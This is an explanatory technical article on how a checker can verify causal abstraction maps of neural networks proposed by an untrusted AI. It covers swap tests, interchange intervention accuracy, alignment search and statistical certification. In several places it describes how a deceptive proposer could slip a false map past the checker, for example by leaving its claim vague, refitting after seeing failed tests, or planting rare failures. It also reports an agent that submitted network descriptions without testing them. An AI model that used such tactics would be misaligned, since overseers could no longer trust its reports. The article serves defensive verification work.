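# Finding and checking causal abstraction maps proposed by an untrusted AI

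## What a causal abstraction map claims and how a swap test checks it

Causal abstraction is a formal account of when a small, readable procedure is a correct simplified description of what a large neural network does. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which procedures trained networks follow. Someone with access to a network can read every weight and compute every activation (the number a neuron produces on a given input) and still not know how the network reaches its answers. A causal abstraction map connects such a procedure to the network by naming a few variables and assigning a part of the network to each. These assignments yield predictions about what the network will output when someone alters those parts.

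Suppose an AI system, the proposer, wrote the map, and nobody has good reason to trust that system. The proposer may have made an honest mistake, or it may prefer that people believe something false about the network. A checker, which is a person or a trusted procedure, must accept or reject the map. The checker can run the network, inspect its internals and change them, but cannot assume that the proposer is telling the truth. How hard the map is to check depends on exactly what the proposer claims by submitting it.

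### Causal models and the equality task

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the values of other variables. An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a chosen value, and the variables downstream still follow their own rules.

A standard toy problem in this literature is the equality task. The input is four objects, and the correct output is true when (x1 = x2) has the same truth value as (x3 = x4). (A,A,B,B) gives true because both pairs match, and (A,B,C,D) gives true because neither does. (A,B,C,C) gives false because only the second pair matches. One obvious procedure checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. As a causal model, this procedure has four input variables, two intermediate variables Y1 and Y2 for the two equalities, and an output Z. This is a high-level model, meaning the small causal model that is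 supposed to describe what the network computes. Setting Y1 to false, regardless of x1 and x2, makes Z depend only on the second pair.

A neural network is also a causal model, but a much bigger one, with a variable for every neuron and rules set by the weights. Researchers studied the relation between two such models before applying it to networks. In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) built on a definition by Rubenstein and colleagues and asked when a coarse causal model faithfully summarises a fine one. One of their examples has 99 voters and two campaign advertisements. The fine model tracks every vote, while the coarse one tracks only the vote totals of three groups of 33 and who won. For the coarse model to be faithful, running an advertisement in the fine model and then adding up the votes should give the same result as running it in the coarse model.

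That requirement is the core of causal abstraction: matching interventions on the two models must have matching results. In symbols, write L for the network, H for the high-level model, τ for the translation from network states to high-level states, and ω(i) for the high-level counterpart of a network intervention i. Then H is an exact abstraction of L if

τ(L after i) = H after ω(i), for every i that has a counterpart.

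The word "every" matters here. Beckers and Halpern construct two unrelated models and show that, under the earlier definition, each counts as a transformation of the other if the only permitted intervention is to do nothing and all the probability is on a single situation. They tightened the definition for this reason. The result is also a practical warning for a checker, because a proposer who chooses which interventions count can make almost anything match.

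### The alignment map

To apply this to a network, somebody has to state which part of the network corresponds to which variable. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) do so for a small network that they built by hand to solve the equality task with three possible objects. Each of the four input objects is encoded as a pair of numbers, so there are eight input neurons. The first hidden layer also has eight neurons. They assign four of these to Y1, the other four to Y2, and the two output neurons to Z, and they leave the neurons in between unassigned. Ordinary runs then determine how activations translate into true and false. Any pattern that the Y1 neurons show on an input whose first two objects match counts as "true". If the same pattern also appeared on an input whose first two objects differ, the translation would contradict itself and the abstraction would fail.

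In a trained network, a variable is rarely confined to its own neurons. It may be spread over many neurons, each of which takes part in several variables. A map can handle this by first describing the layer in new coordinates and then assigning those coordinates to variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) calls the change of coordinates an "alignment map". It must be reversible so that no information is lost and an edited state can go back into the network. The paper treats the assignment of coordinates to variables separately. A checker needs both, and in a wider sense "alignment map" covers both the reversible change of coordinates and the list of which new coordinates belong to which variable of the high-level model.

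*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows how much the coordinates matter, using a network with two hidden neurons that computes "p and q" from inputs coded as 0 and 1. Its hidden values are the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. It outputs true when the hidden values sum to more than 1.8, which gives the correct answer on all four inputs. The natural high-level model stores p in one variable and q in another, and the natural guess is that the first neuron holds p and the second holds q.

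To test that guess, we run the network on p false, q true, but give the first neuron the value it has when both are true. If the neuron holds p, the output should now be true. Instead, the two hidden values are about 0.60 and 0.94, which sum to 1.54, and the network outputs false, so the guess is wrong. Now we rotate the hidden layer back by 20 degrees, make the same replacement on the first of the new coordinates, and rotate the result forward again. The sum is 1.88 and the network outputs true, as predicted. Only the alignment map differs between the two tests. A failed test therefore counts against the submitted map, but it does not show that the network lacks the structure.

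### One swap by hand

The replacement in that example is an interchange intervention, or swap test. It needs two inputs, a base and a source. The checker runs the network on the source and records the part of its internal state that the map assigns to some variable, then runs the network on the base with that part overwritten by the recorded value. The checker performs the same operation on the high-level model, which is easy because its rules are written out, and compares the network's output with the model's.

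On the equality task, let the base be (A,A,B,B), so both equalities and the output are true. Let the source be (A,B,C,C), where the first equality is false. Swapping Y1 from source to base makes the first equality false and leaves the second true, so the high-level model predicts false.

The network's side takes a little arithmetic. In the handcrafted network of Geiger and colleagues, the first hidden layer records how far apart the two objects in each pair lie, and the later layers reduce this to one score:

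score = | d1 − d2 | − (1 − ε)·d1 − (1 − ε)·d2

Here d1 is the distance between the two objects in the first pair, d2 is the distance between those in the second, and ε is a small positive number. The score is positive when exactly one pair matches, so a positive score must be read as false and any other score as true. Suppose different objects are always 1 apart and ε is 0.1.

| Run | First pair equal | Second pair equal | High-level output | Network score | Network output |
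|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (A,A,B,B) | true | true | true | 0 | true |
| Source (A,B,C,C) | false | true | false | 0.1 | false |
| Base, with the first equality taken from the source | false | true | false | 0.1 | false |

The outputs in the last row agree, and the map survives this test.

This test is not very demanding, though, because the base and source have the same second equality. After the swap, the high-level model is in exactly the state it had on the source, so a sloppy map that assigned the whole hidden layer to Y1 would also pass. The source (A,B,B,C) gives a better test. Neither of its pairs matches, so its output is true, like the base's. Swapping only its first equality into the base should change the output to false, which neither input gives by itself. The handcrafted network does output false, again with a score of 0.1. Under the sloppy map, the whole layer would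 come from the source, so the score would be −1.8 and the output would stay true. This intervention would be a counterexample to the sloppy map, because the network and the high-level model disagree on it.

The method for neural networks goes back to *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021). In its first example, a network adds three digits, and the hypothesis is that it adds the first two before it adds the third. The base input (1,2,3) sums to 6 and the source input (4,5,6) sums to 15. If the hypothesis is right, replacing the base's partial sum with the source's should change the answer to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, which again is unlikely to come up by accident. The paper divides the work into three stages: formulating a high-level model, searching for an alignment, and verifying it with swaps. One team carried out all three, but when an untrusted AI proposes the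 map, the AI does the first two and the checker does only the third.

### From single swaps to a score

The three-object equality task has 81 inputs, so there are 6,561 ordered pairs of base and source for swaps of Y1 alone. Geiger and colleagues supply code that verifies that their handcrafted network agrees with the high-level model on every such intervention, including those that swap both variables at once, so the abstraction is exact, at least with respect to swaps. Swaps only write in values that some real input produces, so they don't show what the network would do with an internal state that no input reaches.

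Trained networks seldom achieve perfect correspondence. Geiger and colleagues (2021) say they do not expect it on real problems, since training is approximate and even their best network made errors on the task. Practitioners instead report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of tested swaps on which the network's output agrees with the high-level model's prediction. If they agree on 950 of 1,000 swaps, the IIA is 95%. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, describes IIA as a graded measure of faithfulness. Researchers now apply it well beyond toy networks. For instance, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses it on a Llama language model.

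IIA can reveal differences between high-level models that ordinary accuracy cannot. Geiger and colleagues trained a network on the equality task until it made no errors, then compared it with three high-level models that also solve the task perfectly. For each model, they fitted a rotation by gradient descent, a form of learned alignment search. In the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer, the model with both equalities as intermediate variables reached an IIA of 100%. A model with only the first equality reached 90%, and one that stores only the identity of the first object reached 52%, about chance. These are the best of three runs, scored on the same data used to fit the rotation, so the high figures are probably slightly inflated, but not by nearly enough to explain the gap between 100% and 52%.

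An IIA score is hard to interpret without a description of the base and source pairs used to measure it. When base and source are the same input, a swap changes nothing and IIA is just accuracy. Random samples have a milder version of this problem. With three equally likely objects, two draws match one time in three, so base and source disagree about the first equality in 4/9 of all pairs. Swapping Y1 changes the prediction only on those pairs, so a map that pointed at neurons with no influence on the output would agree on the rest and score about 56%. For this reason, the 2021 study focused on "impactful" pairs, where the swap changes the high-level model's output.

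An average can also hide where the disagreements fall. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern had earlier proposed measuring approximate abstraction by the largest disagreement instead of the mean. That suits a worried checker better, but a single bad case is then enough to fail a map. Another option is to claim only that the map is right on certain inputs, which is a smaller claim than that it is 90% right overall, and often a more useful one. Geiger and colleagues took 1,000 examples, ran all one million ordered swaps among them, and looked for the largest subset within which every swap succeeded. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) likewise splits the inputs into a region where an interpretation holds up and a region where it does not.

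### Two ways to be wrong

A checker can accept a false map, which leaves people relying on a wrong description of the network, or reject a true one, which means someone has to spend time and money looking for another. When the proposer is untrusted, accepting a false map is usually the greater concern.

To control either error, the checker needs an acceptance criterion, a rule fixed before the tests run for which results lead to acceptance. The criterion is sound if false maps do not pass it, except with a stated small probability. That probability should come from something the checker controls, such as a random draw of base and source inputs, and not from an assumption that the proposer has good intentions. The criterion must also accept true maps reasonably often, since a criterion that rejects every map is sound but useless.

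The checker also needs a definition of "false". One counterexample refutes a claim of exact abstraction. If the submission instead claims an IIA of at least 95% over a stated set of swaps, the checker has to estimate a proportion, because one counterexample isn't enough to refute it. A proposer who leaves the claim vague can switch from the exact claim to the weaker one after seeing the test results, which is a good reason to insist on exact wording before testing.

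### Three claims in one submission

The submission "this network solves the task by comparing the two equalities" contains at least three claims, and evidence for one does not support the next.

The narrowest claim is that the map passes the tests. This claim concerns the outcomes of specified swaps, and a sound criterion can address it directly. It is already stronger than the claim that a network behaves well on ordinary inputs. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) audited 50 image-reading networks for which held-out accuracy on the usual kind of image could not show what a network reads. The intended high-level model mispredicted 52% of the interventions that changed at most two variables.

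Passing swap tests is also evidence for the further claim that the network computes this way, but weaker evidence than it looks. IIA compares only final outputs, whereas abstraction requires the intermediate variables to match too. Swapping Y1 should leave Y2 unchanged, for example, and comparing outputs doesn't check that directly. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) makes the general point that even a perfect IIA does not certify causal abstraction, because intermediate variables may still be inconsistent. The evidence is also weaker when the map is less restricted. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be mapped onto any algorithm if there is no limit on the change of coordinates. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) conclude that even when maps are restricted to rotations or linear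 functions, matching behaviour under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful description.

A map can score perfectly on swap tests even when the location stores the inputs to a variable rather than the variable itself. In the rotation paper, Geiger and colleagues also studied BERT, a language model they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single word. A variable for "the first word entails the second", as dog entails mammal, reached an IIA of 100%. But a second rotation split the aligned part almost perfectly into one piece for each word's identity, with an IIA of 97 to 98%, so the location held the two words and the network worked out the entailment relation later. On the equality task, where the map also scored perfectly, the same check failed to split the first equality into its objects (IIA around 51%), which supports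 the reading that this network does store the relation itself.

The remaining claim is that people can use the high-level model to answer the question they care about. A map can be entirely true and still be useless for this. The coarse model of the 99 voters summarises the fine one exactly, but it doesn't show how voter 3 voted. A high-level model with only inputs and an output, and no intermediate variables, abstracts any network whose behaviour it reproduces, but gives no information about how the network produces that behaviour. Beckers and Halpern concede that which differences count as inessential is partly subjective and may depend on the application. Swap tests can't settle which differences are inessential, because that depends on what the checker wants to know.

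## What it costs to find a map

Finding a map takes two searches. The first is for a high-level model, which specifies the variables the network might compute on the way to its answer and the rules for computing them. The second is for the part of the network that represents each variable. Researchers have largely automated the second search, at least on small tasks, but the first still depends mostly on somebody having a good idea.

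### Counting the placements

Suppose the high-level model for the equality task, with variables Y1 and Y2, is already known, and each variable occupies exactly four neurons in a hidden layer of 16. There are 1,820 ways to choose four neurons for Y1 and 495 ways to choose four of the remaining 12 for Y2, which makes 1,820 × 495 = 900,900 placements. Testing each placement with its own batch of 1,000 swaps takes about 900 million swaps, while a checker who receives one finished map runs 1,000.

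Assuming that Y1 and Y2 have four neurons each keeps the number of placements low. If every neuron can instead belong to Y1, to Y2 or to neither, the same layer allows 3^16 placements, about 43 million, and the network may have several layers. For a 768-neuron layer of BERT, Geiger and colleagues estimate that trying every group of 32 neurons would take about 2 × 10^58 seconds.

In practice they tried only blocks of neighbouring neurons. On the equality task the best block placement reached an IIA of 60%, but another placement of whole neurons, which they derived from a learned rotation, scored 73%. No list of neurons will help much when a variable is spread across the layer, as in the two-neuron network with the 20-degree rotation.

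### Distributed alignment search

In 2023 Geiger and colleagues replaced this enumeration with gradient descent. Their method, distributed alignment search (DAS), works as follows.

1. Freeze the network and the high-level model. Pick a layer, and decide how many coordinates each variable gets.
2. Start with an arbitrary rotation R of that layer.
3. Draw a base input, a source input and a variable to swap, say Y1. Work out from the high-level model what the output should be after the swap. This is the target.
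4. Run the network on both inputs and rotate both hidden states with R. Overwrite the base's Y1 coordinates with the source's, rotate back, and let the rest of the network run.
5. Compare the network's output with the target, adjust R slightly to bring them closer, and repeat with new inputs.

In symbols, the edited hidden state is

h_new = R⁻¹( P·R·h_source + (I − P)·R·h_base )

where P keeps the Y1 coordinates and sets the rest to zero. The loss is the cross-entropy between the network's output and the target, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the predicted answer. Suppose the base is (A,A,B,B) and the source is (A,B,B,C), so the target is false. If the network gives false a probability of 0.1 after the swap, the loss is about 2.3. If a better rotation raises that probability to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.1. A small turn of R changes the probability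 a little, so each example yields a direction in which to turn it. A list of neurons offers no such small adjustments.

Geiger and colleagues timed both approaches. Testing 32 neuron placements on the equality task took 31 seconds, about one second each. DAS took 502 seconds, about 500 times as long as testing one placement. At one second per placement, testing the 900,900 placements would take roughly ten days.

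DAS requires researchers to fix the layer and the number of coordinates before training, so they usually train a separate rotation for every combination and keep the best. In a language model with dozens of layers, this sweep uses more compute than any other step.

### Faster ways to choose a location

DAS is still in use, and recent work mostly tries to shorten the sweep. In *PLOT*, Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) credit Wu and colleagues (2023) and the HyperDAS method of Sun and colleagues (2025) with automating parts of it. The method in *PLOT* needs no gradients. For each variable in the high-level model, Chang and colleagues record how a swap changes the output on a fixed set of base and source pairs. They do the same for each candidate site in the network, which may be a neuron, a group of coordinates or a whole layer. The list of effects for each variable or site is its "signature".

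The next step matches the two sets of signatures by optimal transport, which spreads weight from each signature in one set over the signatures in the other so that the total weighted dissimilarity is as small as possible. This gives a table of weights linking each variable to the sites whose swaps have similar effects. Chang and colleagues then use a separate set of pairs to choose how many of the top sites to use and how strongly to change them, and a third set to score the result. For larger networks, they first match variables to whole layers and then search only inside the selected layers. They can also run DAS on the selected layer.

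On the equality task, this means measuring 48 neurons once each instead of testing hundreds of thousands of combinations. But because each site's signature comes from swapping that site alone, the matching can in principle miss a variable whose effect appears only when several sites change together.

| Task and network | Method | IIA on held-out pairs | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality, three layers of 16 neurons | PLOT | 99.3% | 3.9 s |
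| | Full DAS sweep | 99.7% | 184 s |
| Four-bit addition, small recurrent network | PLOT in two stages | 93.6% | 20 s |
| | PLOT, then DAS | 99.1% | 15 s |
| | Full DAS sweep | 99.1% | 55 s |
| Multiple-choice questions, Gemma-2-2B | PLOT in two stages | 86.1% | 68 min |
| | PLOT, then DAS | 87.5% | 25 min |
| | Full DAS sweep | 89.6% | 510 min |

The speed-ups depend on how many rotations DAS has to train. On the equality task, it trained 96 (two variables, three layers and 16 sizes), each taking about two seconds on a laptop. On the multiple-choice task, a method that learns an on-off mask over the layer's principal components scored 85.7% in 15 minutes, about as accurate as PLOT alone and over four times as fast. There is a stronger case for using PLOT to pick the layer before running DAS than for using it alone.

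A checker should also examine PLOT's output, a "handle" made up of a weighted combination of sites with an adjustable strength. Increasing the strength can write in values that the source input never produced, and the result is then no longer an ordinary interchange intervention. Chang and colleagues also note that a handle specifies how to intervene but doesn't translate network states into values of the variable, so it supplies less than a full alignment map.

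### When placement fails

All of these methods take the high-level model as given. So does the causal variable track of *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark. The track compares methods for locating variables, and its division of labour resembles that between proposer and checker. The organisers supply the high-level models and input pairs, entrants submit a location and a set of features for each variable, and the organisers run the swaps on a private test set.

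The baselines published with the benchmark show that placement can work well in real language models. For multiple-choice questions, the high-level model first finds the position of the correct answer and then looks up the letter there. At the best layer, DAS located the position variable with an IIA of 93% in Gemma-2-2B, 91% in Llama-3.1-8B and 100% in Qwen-2.5-0.5B. Mueller and colleagues compared this with whole-state patching, which replaces the entire internal state at a location without any learning, and it reached 77%, 68% and 99%. Learning therefore helped considerably in Gemma and Llama. For the answer letter, whole-state patching alone reached 99 or 100% at the best layer, so a learned map could add little.

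Two-digit addition went much worse. The high-level model is the school method, with a variable for the carried one. Replacing the carry in 17 + 25 with the carry from 30 + 47, where the units don't carry, should change the answer from 42 to 32. At its best layer, DAS reached 65% on Llama-3.1-8B and 35% on Gemma-2-2B, and Mueller and colleagues put the Gemma results at chance. They say the networks may not have a carry variable, or may store it in a non-linear form that a rotation can't isolate. The failed search doesn't show whether the high-level model is false or the search used the wrong coordinates.

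A high-level model can also be wrong even when the placement search succeeds. *Arithmetic in the Wild* studies how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. Earlier work had found that language models represent months in a circle, so the natural high-level model moves six steps round a circle of twelve. DAS easily placed the starting month, the offset and the answer. IIA exceeded 95% for both inputs just before the feed-forward block of layer 18, and reached 100% for the answer after that block. But those three variables would also appear in a high-level model that adds ordinary numbers and then converts the sum into a month.

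To tell the two models apart, the researchers took the relevant part of the internal state from the August question and wrote it into a plain addition prompt. If the network had moved around a circle of twelve, that state should not distinguish 14 from 2. In over 60% of such swaps from month questions, the network output the ordinary sum (14 for the August question) or that sum plus 100, and it never output a month. Questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 9 and 21 for September, also produced different numbers. So the network adds 6 and 8 first, and later layers turn 14 into February. The DAS runs on months alone could not have shown this, because someone had to think of the rival model and then design an experiment for which the two models predict different results.

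There is no obvious way to enumerate such ideas. Even on the 81 inputs of the three-object equality task, a single true-or-false variable can follow any of 2^81 rules, about 2.4 × 10^24. Almost all of these rules are unreadable, so nobody would search the whole list. A person who understands the task can dismiss most of them at once, but that judgment is a different kind of work from adjusting a rotation until a score improves.

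### Why one check costs less than the search

Each DAS training example requires an interchange intervention and a comparison with the high-level model's prediction. A checker does the same to compute IIA, but training must also update the rotation. So if the checker uses no more interventions than training did, checking the map cannot take more compute than the search that produced it, and it normally takes far less. For the equality task, Geiger and colleagues used 640,000 training examples for up to ten passes and 19,200 examples for testing. Training therefore used up to 6.4 million interventions, about 330 times as many as testing, before counting the compute for gradients.

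A proposer might find a map with less compute, for instance by recognising a familiar structure in the weights. This wouldn't make the checker's work harder, because 1,000 swaps take the same compute however the proposer found the map. The checker does need fresh input pairs, because IIA tends to be high on the training pairs. Training a rotation can also inflate the apparent effect in other ways.

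The comparison applies to a sample of swaps. Chang and colleagues use a version of the equality task with 100 possible objects, so there are 10^8 inputs and 10^16 ordered pairs of inputs for a swap of one variable. Running all of them would take over a billion times as many swaps as Geiger and colleagues used to train their rotation. Whether there is a way to avoid running them all is a question about complexity classes.

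If placement takes minutes or hours, a checker can do it without the proposer. The proposer would submit only a high-level model, and the checker would run DAS to try to locate the model's variables. An untrusted proposer then couldn't pick a convenient placement. However, a failed search is ambiguous, as the carry variable illustrates. A sensible compromise might be for the proposer to name a layer and the checker to train the rotation there. The evidence that placement is fast comes from narrow tasks and networks of at most 8 billion parameters, so it may not apply to much larger systems. Where it does, an AI proposer would mainly contribute the high-level model.

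### AI agents as proposers

The closest measurements of this ability come from agents that explain network components somebody else has already selected. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, June 2026) introduced AgenticInterpBench, a benchmark of 84 small transformers with 163 annotated components. Other researchers had trained these networks to follow known programs, so the correct role of each component is known. For example, one network computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. An early component marks each x, and a later one averages the marks.

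Khan and colleagues built an agent called HYVE to work out what a network's components do. The agent receives the relevant components and a few examples of inputs and outputs. It must give each component one of five role labels and a short description, and say what task the whole network performs. HYVE observes a component's activations, proposes a hypothesis, designs an intervention to test it, and writes and runs the code. If the result refutes the hypothesis, it tries again, up to three times. Khan and colleagues ran HYVE with four language models.

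| Model | Correct role label | Quality of component descriptions | Correct task description | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.62 |

The label score is the easiest to overrate because it requires only a choice among five broad categories, and 72 of the 163 components share one label. An agent that always gave that label would score 0.44. The description score is closer to measuring the information needed to build a high-level model, because it depends on what the component does in that particular task. Two AI judges grade each description and the lower grade counts; the best result is 0.59.

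The code score measures only whether the Python ran, not whether it tested anything of interest. Human raters graded the agents' test plans from 0 to 2 on a sample of 17 components. GPT-5.4 had the best plans, at 1.71, but nearly half its code failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the most reliable code, but its plans were weaker, at 1.24. The three stronger models rarely had trouble with hypotheses, since almost all of theirs followed from what the agent had observed. Khan and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is validation. This is mildly encouraging for a checker, who can do the testing and needs only good candidates from the agent.

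An agent may not have tested what it submits. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without HYVE's fixed procedure. It performed a causal intervention in only 15 of them. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in four it inferred the task from the examples without loading the network. Its task descriptions were still correct as often as HYVE's, at a rate of 0.767, so a correct description of a network's task is little evidence that the agent examined how the network performs it.

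The benchmark's networks are small and unusually tidy. For a more realistic test, Khan and colleagues had the models describe ten components that Llama-3-8B uses, or appears to use, when adding three numbers. Human raters judged eight of Claude Sonnet 4.6's descriptions correct and two partly correct. GPT-5.4 had six correct and three partly correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written the best descriptions on the benchmark, had one correct and seven wrong, often because it described a signal that only correlated with the answer as a cause. Ten components of one network are too few to rank the models, but the results show that a good benchmark score may not transfer.

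None of this work proposes a causal abstraction map. HYVE is given the components and describes them in prose, whereas a high-level model needs explicit rules that a checker can run. The other agents that Khan and colleagues review explain single neurons or features, run open-ended experiments, or explain given components much as HYVE does. The review describes no agent that submits a full high-level model with an alignment map. Proposing a map would take fairly little more work on AgenticInterpBench, because its networks were built so that each component holds a known variable of the program. In an ordinary network, an agent would also have to decide which variables to look for and use something like DAS to find where they are.

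## How to check a map on a sample of tests

Once a proposer has submitted a complete map, the checker has to choose which swaps to run. Most networks allow too many swaps to run them all, but the checker can use a random sample to estimate how low the true IIA could plausibly be. The estimate is valid only if the checker carries out the steps in a fixed order.

1. Freeze the submission. The proposer hands over the high-level model, the alignment map and an exact claim, such as "the IIA is at least 90%", and cannot change them afterwards.
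2. Fix the input distribution, which says how to draw base inputs, and the intervention distribution, which says how to draw source inputs and the variables to swap.
3. Draw new tests from those distributions, using random numbers that the proposer can't predict.
4. Run each swap on the network and on the high-level model. Score 1 if the outputs agree and 0 if they don't.
5. Compute a lower confidence bound on the IIA, and accept the map only if the bound reaches the claimed value.

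The map is frozen before the tests are drawn so that it can't be fitted to them. The tests need new inputs, not just new pairings of the inputs used to fit the map, because a rotation fitted to certain hidden states may work better on those states than on others. Each test also needs its own base and source. A thousand inputs make almost a million ordered pairs, but a single unusual input appears in 1,998 of them, so they don't amount to a million independent tests.

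The checker can reuse tests only while the proposer learns nothing about them. If the checker returns a rejected map with a list of the swaps it failed, the proposer can fix the map for just those swaps. Even a score alone reveals a little about the tests, and this adds up over hundreds of submissions. The checker can avoid the problem by drawing new tests for every submission, which takes little compute when the network is easy to run.

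### How many tests

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of independent scores between 0 and 1 is likely to fall from the true average. Asiaee uses it to plan swap tests. To estimate the IIA to within a margin ε, with a probability of at most δ of being further off, the checker needs

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

tests. At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, and a margin of 0.05 takes 738 tests. A margin of 0.01 takes 18,445, because a margin five times smaller needs 25 times as many tests. A checker who needs only the lower bound can replace the 2 in ln(2/δ) with a 1, which cuts 738 to 600.

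The formula does not depend on the number of possible swaps. The equality task with 100 objects has 10^16 ordered pairs of inputs, but 738 random pairs give a margin of 0.05. The three-object version has only 6,561 pairs, so a checker who wants a margin of 0.01 might as well run them all.

A wide margin can also make the checker reject maps that satisfy the claim. Suppose the claim is an IIA of at least 95% and the checker runs 738 tests with a margin of 0.05. A map must then pass every test. A map with a true IIA of 97% satisfies the claim, but it would fail about 22 of the 738 tests, so the checker would reject it. With 18,445 tests, the margin falls to 0.01 and the same map needs to score only 96%, so it would almost certainly pass.

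Hoeffding's inequality requires more tests than necessary for a good map, because it allows for scores that vary as much as possible, and a good map's scores are nearly all 1. If each test has a yes-or-no score, the checker can compute the probabilities exactly instead. If the true IIA is below 95%, the chance of 59 agreements in a row is below 5%, so 59 agreements in 59 tests are enough to support the claim that the IIA is at least 95%, with 95% confidence.

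If swaps fail at rate p, the chance of seeing no failure in n tests is (1 − p)^n. This drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a thousand tests without a failure rule out failure rates above roughly 0.3% with 95% confidence. To rule out a rate of one in a million, the checker needs about 3 million tests without a failure, which would take about 35 days on a single machine at one second per test. Sampling therefore catches common errors well but is likely to miss rare ones, including any that a proposer has planted. It can't show that there are no failures unless the sample covers every case.

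### Choosing among many maps

The figure of 738 applies to checking one map. If a proposer submits 1,000 maps and the checker keeps the one that scores best on the same tests, that map may have scored best by luck. With a 5% chance of error for each map, up to 50 of the 1,000 estimates could be off by more than the margin, and the highest estimate is more likely than most to be one of them.

The standard correction divides the permitted error δ by the number of maps. For 1,000 maps, this raises the requirement from 738 tests to 2,120. For a million maps it is 3,501, less than five times the figure for a single map, because the requirement grows logarithmically with the number of maps. But every map has to go through all the tests, so it usually takes less work to choose the best map on one batch and then test only that map on 738 fresh pairs.

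The same problem arises when a proposer resubmits after each rejection, because a checker who applies the original rule every time gives a bad map a new 5% chance of being accepted. The checker can instead allow half of the 5% error for the first submission, a quarter for the second, and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5%. The tenth submission then needs about 2,125 tests.

### Looking at the results as they come in

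Checkers usually look at the results during testing, perhaps after 100 swaps and again after 500, and stop when the answer seems clear. An ordinary confidence interval isn't reliable when used this way, because each look is another chance for a bad map to appear good. Certified Interventional Fidelity (CIF), which Asiaee published in July 2026, is a set of methods whose guarantees hold however often the checker looks and whenever the checker stops.

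The simplest version spreads the permitted error over all possible stopping points, giving less to each later one. Even a perfect map then needs 4,172 tests before the checker can certify an IIA of at least 95%.

A better version, which Asiaee takes from the statisticians Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, treats the test as a betting game. Suppose the checker wants to rule out an IIA of 90% or less. The checker starts with an imaginary $1 and bets on agreement before every swap, at odds that would be fair if the true IIA were exactly 90%. After each swap, the balance is multiplied by

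1 + λ(d − m)

where d is 1 for a disagreement and 0 for an agreement, m is the disagreement rate under test (here 0.1), and λ is the size of the bet. If λ is −0.5, an agreement multiplies the balance by 1.05 and a disagreement multiplies it by 0.55. At an IIA of 90% these average out to 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1, so the checker should not expect to make money. In a fair game of this kind, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20. A checker whose balance reaches $20 can therefore rule out 90% with 95% confidence, no matter how often they looked.

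With this bet, 62 agreements in a row are enough, and each disagreement requires about 12 further agreements. CIF sets the bet from earlier results and caps it at 0.5 in either direction. To test the guarantee, Asiaee ran 500 simulated evaluations, checking the results after every ten swaps and stopping as soon as the interval excluded a chosen value. The 95% betting intervals contained the true value 96.6% of the time.

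Asiaee tried CIF on two kinds of claim. In the first, the network reads handwritten digits from MNIST, and the "high-level model" is a smaller copy that keeps or merges some of the 512 units in one layer. In the second, the claim is that a few attention heads (components that move information between words) let GPT-2 Small complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". For this claim, the score measures how much of the network's preference for the right name returns when the chosen heads' original activations are restored in a corrupted run, rather than IIA.

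| Claim | Estimated score | Runs to certify 0.90, betting | Runs to certify 0.90, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, the 256 units that vary most | 0.990 | 64 | 1,141 |
| MNIST, units merged down to 256 | 0.984 | 93 | 1,219 |
| MNIST, 256 units chosen at random | 0.954 | 249 | 3,549 |
| MNIST, all 512 units kept | 1.000 | 64 | 889 |
| GPT-2, 13 heads | 0.972 | 102 | 1,875 |
| GPT-2, 3 heads | 0.964 | 110 | over 2,000 |

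Betting cuts the number of runs by a factor of 13 to 18 wherever both methods reached 0.90. Sixty-four runs is close to the minimum the capped bet allows, and the unaltered network also needs 64. A checker who fixes the number of tests in advance can make the same claim after only 29 tests, if all of them pass, so being able to stop at any time still requires more tests, though not many more.

The GPT-2 rows also show a gap in this kind of certificate. Three heads recover almost as much of the behaviour as 13, so the checker can't tell from a high score whether the other ten belong in the explanation. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, test for this separately. They check whether a circuit (a small subnetwork said to produce some behaviour) preserves the behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to it, and whether it contains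 anything unnecessary. Of the six published circuits they tested, those that researchers had built into a network by hand met the criteria, and those found in trained networks met them to varying degrees.

### Searching for failures

A suspicious checker will want to test more of the swaps that look likely to fail. CIF permits this if the checker still draws part of the sample from the intervention distribution and reweights the results. Suppose a worrying class of sources makes up 1% of that distribution. The checker draws 70% of tests from the intervention distribution and the other 30% from the worrying class, which then makes up 30.7% of the sample. Each test from that class gets a weight of 0.01/0.307, or about 0.03, and every other test gets a weight of about 1.43. The weighted average is still an unbiased estimate of the disagreement rate under the intervention distribution. The checker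 may use all earlier results to decide what to sample next, but must decide before seeing the next score. Base inputs must still come from their original distribution.

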